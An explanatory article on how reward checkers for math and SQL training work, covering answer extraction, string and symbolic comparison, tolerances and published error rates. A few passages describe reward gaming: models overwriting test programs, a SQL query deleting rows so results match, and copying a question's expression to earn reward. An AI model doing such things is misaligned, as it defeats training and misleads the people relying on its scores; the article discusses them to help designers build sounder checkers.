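# Checking Answers for Reward in Math and SQL: String Matching, Execution Results and Their Errors

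## How does checking an answer become a reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards set by a program that checks whether each output is correct. This program, called the checker here and the "verifier" in many papers, compares the output with a reference answer stored with the problem and usually returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Developers use RLVR where this comparison is easy: mathematics with a definite final answer, computer code, and SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

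The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one family of open models was built. Earlier methods took their reward from a second neural network, trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a plain function that gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Others had already done this for math alone, but the name from *Tulu 3* is the one that remained in use. Nobody has to grade the outputs by hand, but the function can make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever it accepts.

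### From verdicts to advantages

Much current work pairs the checker with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step of training goes as follows. The model receives a problem and writes several outputs, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ. The checker scores each one. The algorithm then computes each output's group advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

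Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output gets the same advantage, so a correct final answer raises the probability of every step before it, including unsound ones.

GRPO uses the group average as a baseline. The older algorithm that *Tulu 3* used needs a separate network to estimate how well the model should do on a given problem, so GRPO saves that network's memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and still took its rewards from a learned reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model, made pairing GRPO with programmed checks popular, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors.

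Suppose that four of eight outputs are correct and the checker judges all eight correctly. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct output gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. (*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does the same calculation for a group of four.) Now suppose the checker rejects one of the correct outputs because the reference is 1/2, the output ends in 0.5, and the program compares text. Only three outputs now get a reward of 1, so the mean drops to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484. This one error changes all eight advantages. The three accepted outputs now get about +1.29, the rejected one falls from +1 to about −0.77, and the four wrong ones rise from −1 to about −0.77. Training therefore pushes against the wrong outputs less than before, and pushes against the rejected correct output just as hard as against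 the wrong ones.

Accepting a wrong output has the opposite effect. If the checker accepts the four correct outputs and one wrong one, those five get about +0.77 each and the other three get about −1.29 each.

The effect of a single error depends on how many outputs in the group the checker accepts. When it accepts a share p of them, each accepted output gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). If it accepts only one output of eight, that output gets about +2.65 and the others get −0.38. On a hard problem that the model seldom gets right, one wrongly accepted output can therefore receive the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. If the checker instead rejects the only correct output, all eight rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the problem contributes nothing to that training step. Whether such errors cancel out or accumulate over a training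 run depends heavily on their pattern.

The exact values vary with the implementation. *Residual Advantage* (2026) also uses groups of eight but takes the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven rather than by eight as in the example above. An evenly split group would therefore get ±0.94 instead of ±1. Gupta and Joshi note a variant that does not divide by the spread.

The reward is also not always 0 or 1. *Tulu 3* gave 10 for a correct answer. Under the group formula that choice would make no difference, because the division cancels it, but the division does not cancel the effect of partial credit. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 1.0 for a query whose result matches the reference, 0.2 for one that runs but returns something else, and 0 for one that fails to run. If the plain formula is applied to that part of the reward alone, in a group where no query is right but half of them run, the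 runnable wrong queries get +1, the same as a correct output gets in an evenly split group.

### Tables, queries and results

A database table is like a spreadsheet, with named columns and one row per record. A table called students might have a row for each student and columns for name, gender and year of entry. A SQL query describes what to fetch from one or more tables. For example, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'F'` counts the rows whose gender column contains F. The database runs the query and returns the result as a table, which in this case is a single cell containing a number. In training, the model receives a question in ordinary language and a description of the tables, and writes a query. The reference answer is a gold query, which a human annotator wrote or approved.

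Math and SQL need different checks because a math solution ends in a short answer, while a SQL output is a program. A math solution may run to pages of argument that a simple program cannot judge, so the checker compares only the final number, fraction or interval with the reference. It uses either string rules or symbolic comparison, in which computer algebra tests whether the two expressions are equal. In SQL, the same request can be written correctly in many ways. One writer may join two tables, for example, while another nests one query inside another. Comparing the text would reject most of these alternatives, so the checker runs the model's query and the reference, or gold, query on the database and compares their outputs. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, write the usual SQL reward as 1 if the outputs are the same and 0 if they are not, a test known as execution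 match.

Their example is the question of how many female students are enrolled. The gold query reads only the students table. The model's query also joins enrolment and course tables it does not need, but it returns the same count and gets a reward of 1. Another query has the right structure but filters for 'Female' where the database stores 'F'. It gets 0, the same as a completely made-up query. The 0 is correct because the count is wrong, but it doesn't show which part of the query caused the error.

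The math check doesn't cover the reasoning, and the SQL check doesn't cover the query itself, only the result of running it on one particular set of rows.

### Two errors and four percentages

A false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Both definitions need a standard of correctness from outside the checker. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical perfect checker as that standard and contrast its reward with the reward the model actually earns in training. In practice, studies need a substitute for the perfect checker, such as human review, the judgement of a stronger language model, or test cases built so that the right verdict is known in advance.

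The designer also chooses what counts as correct. Most studies require only a right final answer. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. The needless join raises the same issue for SQL. Nair and colleagues treat it as an error that the reward misses, because it slows the query and could break it if someone reorganises the database.

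Even with a fixed standard, "the checker is wrong 10% of the time" can mean at least four things:

- the share of correct outputs rejected, which is the false-negative rate, or one minus recall;
- the share of rejections that were correct;
- the share of wrong outputs accepted, which is the false-positive rate;
- the share of acceptances that were wrong, or one minus precision.

A hypothetical checker rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones. It checks 1,000 outputs from a strong model, 900 of them correct, and 1,000 from a weak model, 100 of them correct.

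| Source of outputs | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 810 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Weak model | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 |

For the strong model, half of the rejected answers were correct (90 of 180) and about 1.2% of the accepted answers were wrong (10 of 820). For the weak model, about 1.2% of the rejected answers were correct and half of the accepted answers were wrong. The checker is the same in both rows. Any percentage of rejected or accepted answers depends on the quality of the model as well as the checker, so it will change as training improves the model, even if the checker treats every type of output as before.

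Published work does confuse these rates. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, then ran a widely used rule-based checker over them. The checker rejected 226,000 responses that had put an answer in the required box. Two other language models both marked 87,000 of those as correct, and when the researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand, 199 were correct. The 87,000 are 38.5% of the rejections, but the abstract describes them as "over 38% of model-generated responses". They are under 9% of all responses, which number more than a million. The paper's counts do not quite determine the share of correct responses that were rejected, but it would be somewhere near 10% if the checker accepted most of the remaining responses.

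*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) mentions false-negative rates "near 38%" on real model outputs and credits them to a different paper. This is probably the same figure at second hand. If so, the share of rejections that were wrong was reported as the share of correct outputs that were rejected, which makes the error rate look roughly four times as high.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based math checkers had an average recall of 86%, so they rejected 14% of correct outputs, and a precision above 99%, so fewer than 1% of the outputs they accepted were wrong. A checker with such high precision can still accept more than 1% of the wrong outputs it checks. For example, given 900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, a checker with 86% recall and 99% precision would accept about 8 of the wrong ones.

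A checker's error rates also depend on which answers are counted. Xin tested four checkers on rewritten reference answers that were correct by construction. One crashed or otherwise gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted the rest. It therefore rejected either 0% or 12.7% of these correct answers, depending on whether a missing verdict counts as a rejection. Training still requires a reward for the answers without a verdict, and if that reward is 0, the effect is the same as a rejection. Xin also reports that this checker accepted 16.0% of 1,287 answers that were deliberately off by one. Because these wrong answers all follow one pattern, that rate gives little idea of how many of a model's own mistakes the checker would accept.

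Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, measured on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of the run. This seems right because neither rate can be calculated from the other, and the outputs change in form as well as quality while the model learns.

### Where an error can enter

Gupta and Joshi trace wrong rewards to four sources: the reference, the extraction of the answer, the comparison, and access that lets the model alter the checker.

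If the reference answer is wrong, even a checker that compares answers perfectly will reject correct outputs and accept any output that repeats the annotator's mistake. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, drew 600 items at random from the training part of BIRD, a large collection of questions and gold queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correction. The share of wrong rewards can differ from this figure, since a flawed item can still give many outputs the right reward. A reference can also be correct but incomplete, as when a math problem has several valid answers and the dataset lists only one. Zhu and Kang distinguish annotation errors from errors in the checking program, which they regard as often fixable engineering problems, while wrong annotations take a lot of work to find and must be corrected one at a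 time. Both kinds make the reward equally wrong, but rewriting the checker helps only with the program's own errors.

The checker has to find the answer before it can compare anything. For grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* took the last number in the output. An output ending "so Ana has 12 apples left, enough for 3 days" would then yield 3 instead of 12. Many math checkers read only what the model has put inside a box command, which is tidier, but they miss a correct answer left outside the box. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which the choice of extraction method alone shifted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

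The comparison can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Huang and colleagues give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which rule-based checkers struggle to match. In SQL, a wrong query can return the right result by luck. One case Nair and colleagues list is a query that reads the wrong column when that column happens to hold the right value.

Access is a separate problem, because the model may be able to change a checking program that was sound. This happens mainly in coding tasks, where the model may work in the same environment as the tests that grade it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite the test program. A math checker that receives a short piece of text doesn't give the model this access. SQL falls between the two, because the checker executes what the model wrote. If the database connection allowed changes, an output that deleted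 the rows before the gold query ran could make the results match by leaving both empty. A read-only connection prevents this.

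## How is a boxed math answer compared with the reference?

A math checker extracts the final answer from the output, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form) and compares it with the reference. Gupta and Joshi list string rules, numeric tolerances and symbolic comparison as methods for the last step. Designers combine these parts differently, so two checkers that both "check the boxed answer" can give different results for the same output.

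Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The command `\frac{1}{2}` prints one half, `\dfrac{1}{2}` prints it larger, and `\boxed{}` draws a frame around the contents of its braces. A typical solution ends with a boxed answer such as `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`.

### Finding the answer

A fraction inside the box has its own braces, so a program that reads up to the first closing brace would get only `\frac{1`. Programs usually avoid this by counting braces, adding one for each opening brace and subtracting one for each closing brace. The box ends where the count reaches zero, which in this example runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing checkers, gives code that does this, starting from the last box in the output because a model may have boxed an intermediate result earlier.

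Other prompts ask the model to end with a line such as "Answer: 1/2". The checker looks for "Answer:" and takes the rest of the line. Some checkers search only the last few hundred characters, which is quick and skips most of the reasoning, but they can miss the answer if a long closing remark follows it.

If the marker is missing, the designer can either record no answer or search for something that looks like one. To measure how much this choice matters, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction rules to the same outputs from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 grade-school problems. Taking the last number anywhere in the output gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate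 arithmetic.

The last-number rule scored highest here, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), also by Verma, warns that this rule can score well by reading intermediate numbers. For training, the paper recommends treating a missing or malformed box as no answer. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), one output answers several problems. If normal extraction fails, the parser instead tries to recover the answers by collecting every box and assigning the boxes to the problems in order. This recovers answers from about 1% of outputs, but it can mistake a boxed intermediate result for an answer.

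### A checker that compares text

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and several universities, describes an open system for training reasoning models. NVIDIA includes an adapted version of its math checker in NeMo RL, a training library. According to NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, the default check works as follows:

1. Keep the last 300 characters of the output. A comment in the code justifies the limit by noting that the longest answer in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has 159 characters.
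2. Find the last "Answer:" and take the rest of that line. If there is none, use the text "[INVALID]" as the answer.
3. If the answer contains an equals sign, keep only what follows the last one.
4. Delete spaces, the articles "a" and "an", and about 40 fixed expressions, many of them units such as "km", "hours" and "degrees".
5. If part of the answer stands between dollar signs, which mark a formula in LaTeX, keep only that part. Remove text and box commands but keep their contents, and expand the shorthand `\frac12` to `\frac{1}{2}`.
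6. If only digits and commas remain, delete the commas, so that 1,000 becomes 1000.
7. Apply steps 3 to 6 to the reference, and return 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 if they are not.

There is also a strict mode, which reads the last box within the final 100 characters and compares its contents with the reference without any clean-up, so an answer with a stray space inside the box is rejected.

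The default rules delete characters regardless of meaning, so different answers can become identical. "5 km" and "5 cm" both become "5". The text "1,2", which might be a list of two solutions, becomes "12". If the reference is "x=3, y=5", the answer "x=7, y=5" passes, because step 3 discards everything before the last equals sign in both. Equivalent answers can also fail to match. "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example from Huang and colleagues, become "3" and "180". The code also has no rule for `\dfrac`, so it rejects `\dfrac{1}{2}` when the reference is `\frac{1}{2}`. Some of the deleted expressions, such as "sue" and "childrentickets", look like leftovers from individual problems.

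### Comparing numbers

A numeric comparison converts both answers to decimal numbers and allows a small difference. The version in NVIDIA's guide first tests whether the cleaned texts are identical. If they aren't, it accepts the answer when the two numbers differ by at most 0.000001, or by at most one millionth of the larger number. With a reference of 0.5, it accepts 0.50 and 0.5000001.

The tolerance also lets some wrong answers through. Under this rule, 1000001 passes for 1000000, and 0 passes for 0.0000005. The checker that Xin saw accept off-by-one answers did so for the same reason, with a looser tolerance of one part in 10,000. NVIDIA advises choosing a tolerance that suits the task's units and required precision.

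The Python function that converts an answer to a number accepts "0.5" but not "1/2", so the checker can't compare a fraction numerically unless it evaluates the fraction first.

### Comparing expressions with Math-Verify

Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, relies on SymPy, a computer algebra system for Python. Its documentation (*Math-Verify*) describes three stages.

In the first stage, the library searches the output with a ranked list of patterns. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) ranks an explicit closing sentence such as "Final answer is 3. I hope" first. The shorter "final answer is 3" and a box tie for second, followed by "answer: 3", then "answer is 3", and finally any bare expression. If a pattern matches several times, the library starts from the last match and returns the first one it can convert into a SymPy expression. Hugging Face recommends asking the model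 for a boxed answer and ranking the box pattern first.

The second stage is parsing. The library tidies the LaTeX, repairs common mistakes, removes units and converts percentages, so that 10% becomes 0.1. It then uses a formal grammar to turn the text into a SymPy expression, which stores the answer's mathematical structure instead of its characters. In the documentation's example, "10 cm" becomes 10, so "5 km" and "5 cm" would probably match here as well.

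In the third stage, comparison, the library first runs quick tests of whether the normalised texts are identical and whether the expressions have the same structure apart from the order of terms, as a + b and b + a do. It then compares numerical values to a set precision, and simplifies the difference between the two expressions to see whether it is zero. For example, subtracting x² + x from x(x + 1) and expanding leaves 0. Sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities have their own rules.

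*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* runs similar tests in a different order. It first compares the answers symbolically, then checks whether they agree numerically to within 0.000001, and finally compares their cleaned text. When an answer needs to pass only one test in such a chain, each added test can accept correct answers that the others miss, but it also adds its own false positives.

The order of the two inputs matters in Math-Verify. The library accepts the interval (1, 2) as an answer when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality as an answer when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face designed it this way because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question.

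Math-Verify reads LaTeX only inside math delimiters or a box, so taking the answer out of its box before passing it to the library can also cause errors. NVIDIA's guide puts the reference back in a box first. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* has an option to add delimiters, which is off by default.

### Six answers, three comparisons

The table shows the result of each comparison for six extracted answers, all equal to one half, when the reference is 1/2. The text column follows from the NeMo RL code, and the numeric column from the code in NVIDIA's guide, assuming that the guide's clean-up removes only math delimiters.

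| Answer | DAPO text comparison | Numeric tolerance | Math-Verify | Basis for the Math-Verify verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | accept | accept | accept | derived from the documentation |
| `0.5` | reject | reject | accept | tested on this pair |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | reject | reject | accept | derived from the documentation |
| `2/4` | reject | reject | accept | tested on other unreduced fractions |
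| `1/2.` | reject | reject | reject | tested on the LaTeX form |
| `50%` | reject | reject | accept | derived from the documentation |

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) tested the answer 0.5 and found that a DAPO-style text comparison rejected it and Math-Verify accepted it. The numeric column accepts no more answers than the text column because the reference is stored as a fraction. If the dataset stored it as 0.5, the numeric check would accept 0.5 and reject 1/2.

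Xin tested 2,062 cases of unreduced fractions, such as 2/4. Math-Verify accepted all of them with its LaTeX extraction and rejected all when restricted to plain expressions. The table shows the results with LaTeX extraction.

Xin found that both configurations rejected `\frac{1}{2}.` when the reference was `\frac{1}{2}`, although the documentation lists dots among the minor formatting that Math-Verify fixes. This may matter less in training than it appears to from the table, because a model that ends a sentence with a box normally puts the full stop after the closing brace, so brace counting leaves it out of the extracted answer.

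Percentages are hard to compare because a dataset may store 50% as 50, 0.5 or 1/2. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, which documents another checker built on SymPy, includes tests in which 3.04 and 0.0304 count as equal. This lets the checker accept a correct answer written as a percentage, but it would also accept some answers that are wrong by a factor of 100.

### Extraction can matter more than comparison

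*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, published in May 2026, applied three checkers to the same outputs from two Qwen3 base models. In the post, "base" means the released models before its authors trained them further. The prompt specified a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned to box its answers in earlier training and often wrote only the box.

The first checker looked for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compared cleaned text. The second did the same but looked for a box when it found no "Answer:" line. The third was Math-Verify. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, measured with each checker.

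| Model and test | "Answer:" only, text | Box as fallback, text | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 65.42 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 68.75 | 70.42 |

According to the post, the "Answer:" rule missed roughly 60% to 98% of the responses. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, adding the box raised the score by 59.6 points, and switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2. Math-Verify helped much less on AIME, an American competition whose answers are all integers, where it added at most 3.3 points and the box added 62 to 75.

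The post attributes the 18.2-point gain to symbolic comparison, and examples such as matching √8 with 2√2 support this. But Math-Verify also uses its own rules to extract answers. AIME answers are integers, which rarely need symbolic comparison, so Math-Verify's small gains there probably come from extraction. Some of the gain on MATH-500 may come from extraction too.

The post's text comparison differs slightly from NeMo RL's because it includes a rule that converts `\dfrac` to `\frac`. The difference may come from the post's own extension of the DAPO scripts, and it means the name "the DAPO checker" doesn't identify one exact check.

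A change in output format can also raise a model's score under one checker and lower it under another. After Qwen3-8B was trained to write shorter solutions, it used the "Answer:" line far more often. Its MATH-500 score rose to 84.97% under the first checker but fell to 93.00% under Math-Verify, which could not extract some plain-text answers, such as names, from that line. A second pass that put the text after "Answer:" in a box recovered 3.23 points, nearly the whole drop.

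An earlier experiment by Sang, Xu and colleagues, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, gives a smaller estimate of the extraction effect. They ran Qwen3 without its long reasoning mode and with nearly the same prompt. The "Answer:" rule missed a correct boxed answer in 18.1% of outputs from the smallest model and 2.7% from the largest. Counting those answers as correct raised the smallest model's accuracy from 35.6% to 53.7%, still well below its accuracy when the prompt asked for a box. The unfamiliar instruction seems to have made the solutions themselves worse, and changing the checker can't fix that.

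Similar failures affected the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that required the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) reports that rescoring 3,751 models with the company's own library credited them with an average of 61 more correct answers out of 1,324. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually boxed their answers and the old checker could not extract boxed answers. The new library changed extraction, parsing and comparison together, so the average doesn't show how much each change contributed.

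### Why use strict strings at all?

Text comparison is fast, and its running time is predictable. *DAPO* samples 16 outputs for each of 512 problems at every step, so each step needs 8,192 verdicts. Comparing that many short strings takes almost no time, but a single symbolic simplification can be slow or never finish. NVIDIA's guide recommends running symbolic checks with a time limit, in a separate process that the system can stop. HKUST-NLP's batch checker allows 5 seconds by default, and CAMEL-AI's allows 30. With a time limit, the same answer might pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

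A string checker also has no mathematical parser that can fail. In Xin's tests, the string normaliser returned a verdict on every input, while the checker that ran a chain of tests ending in SymPy crashed on some rewrites.

NeMo RL's verdicts are easier to predict than Math-Verify's. A developer can read the NeMo RL rules and work out any verdict by hand, as in the table of six answers, while Math-Verify's verdicts can change with the version. Hugging Face's *Releases* records that if an output boxed 1 and then revised the answer to a boxed 2, versions before 0.4.1 read the answer as the pair 1, 2. Later versions made further changes to how the library handles equations, percentages and boxes. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* uses Math-Verify if it is installed and otherwise compares cleaned text, so the same training script can apply different rules on two machines.

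*What Broke & Why* argues against strict comparison in training because a model penalised for cosmetic differences in correct answers learns to produce the formatting the parser accepts instead of doing the mathematics. It recommends extracting the answer strictly from the box, then using Math-Verify to compare it with the reference. Hugging Face recommends being stricter about LaTeX in training than in evaluation. It advises switching off the repair of malformed commands when the verdict serves as a reward, so that the model has to write valid LaTeX.

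*DAPO* avoided most of this conflict by changing the problems. A language model rewrote the questions so that every answer became an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 problems, and for integers a text comparison with light clean-up is usually enough. NVIDIA's guide similarly recommends using the narrowest rule that covers all valid answers. However, the rewriting loses some information, so a model can reach the wrong number and still earn the reward. For example, (1 + √5)/2 and (2 + √5)/1 both give 8.

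## How often does the math check get it wrong?

On short math answers, rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct outputs. Published estimates of how often this happens range from about 5% to nearly half. The range is wide partly because researchers test the checkers on different material and divide the errors by different totals.

### Rewriting answers so that equality is certain

In an audit published in September 2026, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers under rules that cannot change their value, such as leaving a fraction unreduced or adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite was therefore a false negative, and no person or stronger model had to confirm it. Other rules did change the value, so any acceptance was a false positive. Across 43 rules and four checkers, Xin collected 307,420 verdicts.

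Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. For example, the string rules aren't designed to reduce fractions, so Xin didn't count it as an error when they rejected 12/36 for 1/3. The acceptance rates below are therefore based on about 114,000 verdicts. The last column compares all four checkers on the same 31,266 rewrites, using Xin's counts for the forms outside each checker's scope.

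| Checker | Rewrites scored | Accepted | Verdict returned | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String clean-up rules | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | about 87% |
| Chain of tests ending in SymPy | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | about 42% |

The scores ranging from 53.8% to 95.2% come from different inputs, as the second column shows, although Xin describes the range as a difference "on identical inputs". On the full set, the string rules lose their lead because they rejected every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set. The results also depend on the reference answers, 2,000 of which Xin created because sets and intervals are rare in the public datasets. Without those, the string rules score 87.8% and the SymPy chain 88.3%, so the top two swap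 places, although Xin reports that the order stays the same.

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. That total includes 8,313 rewrites that are outside the plain configuration's stated scope and that it mostly rejects. On the rewrites within the stated scope of both, the disagreement rate was about 36%, calculated from Xin's counts. That is still a lot for one library with one setting changed, and it supports Xin's advice to report the extraction setting and the version with any score.

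Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration. A full stop or a line break after the answer was enough to cause one. Xin concludes that the remaining errors come from untidy strings, not from difficult mathematical grammar. But the 93.0% partly reflects the design of the test, because half of all the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation. The configuration handled sets just as badly, rejecting 37.5% of the rewritten sets and 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites. Sets account for only 3.8% of its failures because the test included just 634 rewritten sets. The configuration rejected just under 3% of all rewrites that didn't involve whitespace or punctuation.

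### Rejecting an answer and returning no verdict

Whenever the SymPy chain failed, it returned no verdict. More than half of these failures were on unreduced fractions, which it never parsed. The string checker's failures were all cases where it wrongly rejected correct answers. Looser comparison rules would help with those but not with the SymPy chain's failures, which require a better parser or a second checker to fall back on.

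Mixing up the two kinds of failure can also hide false positives. As Xin points out, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

Some systems distinguish between wrong equations and equations the checker can't judge. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a SymPy program that checks equations while a model is still writing. Each check has four possible outcomes: the equation holds, it fails, the program can't evaluate it, or time runs out. The program interrupts the model only if the equation fails. A designer could treat a missing verdict as neutral in training too, by leaving that output out of the group.

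### Rejections on real outputs

Xin's audit gives no error rate for training, because Xin trained no model and the mix of rewrites doesn't match what models produce. Huang and colleagues measured errors on real responses. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets and collected 8,000 responses from models of different strengths. GPT-4o, a general language model, judged whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 responses, some from a fifth set on general science, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

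The table gives each checker's recall, the percentage of correct responses it accepted, for the larger of two reasoning models in the study. VERL's checker mainly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 86 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 92 | 58 |
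| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 93 | 47 |

The paper's average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers covers only VERL's string comparison. The two LaTeX parsers reject about half as many correct math responses as VERL's does. Precision was above 99% almost everywhere, and the lowest value on the math sets was 98.8%, for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1.

Recall fell on harder data and with stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on the two reasoning models and was higher on the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models solve, which tend to have answers that are harder to compare. In one of their examples, the reference is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4) and the model writes n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the reference is π/4 and the model answers 45°, which is correct because the question asks for an angle. If they are right, recall measured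 before training will overstate recall later, once the model starts solving the harder problems.

Math-Verify rejected 20.1% of Xin's rewrites but only 5% to 12% of the correct responses to math problems, presumably because models seldom put a stray full stop or line break inside the answer. These measurements don't fit Xin's claim that the audit's rates are a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real outputs.

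Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the responses rejected by another rule-based program, Prime Verifier, were correct. Their count leaves out correct answers that were rejected because they weren't in a box. It also misses any correct response that either of their two language-model judges failed to recognise, so the true share could be somewhat higher. For problems from CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were mistaken. The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

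### Why 14% and 38.5% do not conflict

VERL's 14% is a share of correct responses, and the 38.5% is a share of rejected ones, which rises with the quality of the model. If a checker accepts no wrong answers, has recall R, and checks a model that is right a share a of the time, then the share of its rejections that were correct is

a(1 − R) / (a(1 − R) + 1 − a)

When a check has a recall of 90%, meaning it accepts 90% of correct answers, the share of its rejections that are mistakes rises with the model's accuracy. That share is about 2% when the model is right 20% of the time, 9% at 50%, 38% at 86%, and 66% at 95%.

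Xu and colleagues' counts suggest a recall near 90%, which is close to the case of 86% and falls between VERL's and Math-Verify's. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar measurement, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also report wrongly rejected answers as a share of all sampled outputs, a third denominator. In their own training runs, about 20% of outputs were correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected. They had chosen the training problems partly because a model passed them only one time in four. If Prime Verifier decided those passes, which seems likely, the selection favoured problems that looked hard only because it kept rejecting correct answers. The share would probably be lower on an unselected set of problems.

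These averages don't show how the errors are spread over problems. If a model usually answers in degrees and the reference is in radians, the checker may reject all eight outputs in a group. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, which found a correlation of 0.53 between rejection errors within groups of eight (0 would mean independent errors, and 1 would mean that the checker wrongly rejects either all the outputs for a problem or none of them). Some of this correlation may only reflect that certain problems are hard.

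### Wrong answers that pass

With the SymPy chain's relative tolerance of 0.0001, the answer 10,001 passes when the reference is 10,000:

|10,001 − 10,000| / 10,000 = 1/10,000 = 0.0001

For a reference of 5,000, an off-by-one answer has a relative error of 0.0002 and fails. For a reference of 1,000,000, the checker allows an error of 100. Xin's results match this arithmetic. The SymPy chain rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers where the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate of 16.0% is therefore the share of test references that were 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

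This tolerance is harmless on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999 and the allowance stays below 0.1. A looser tolerance could accept wrong integers. A grading prompt in *CompassVerifier* (2025), which presents a language model trained to check answers, allows a 1% error for decimal numbers. A program that applied this rule to integers would accept 101 for 100. Testing integers for exact equality and keeping the tolerance for decimals avoids the problem.

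Symbolic comparison ignores the form of an answer, so it can accept a wrong answer when the problem asks for a specific form. If a problem asks the model to expand (x + 1)², the reference is x² + 2x + 1. A model that returns (x + 1)² hasn't expanded anything, but the checker accepts the answer because the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. Language-model judges can make the same mistake. The grading prompt in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) lists this same pair as an example of equivalent answers. Similarly, a model asked to reduce 12/36 to lowest terms would earn the reward by copying the fraction from the question.

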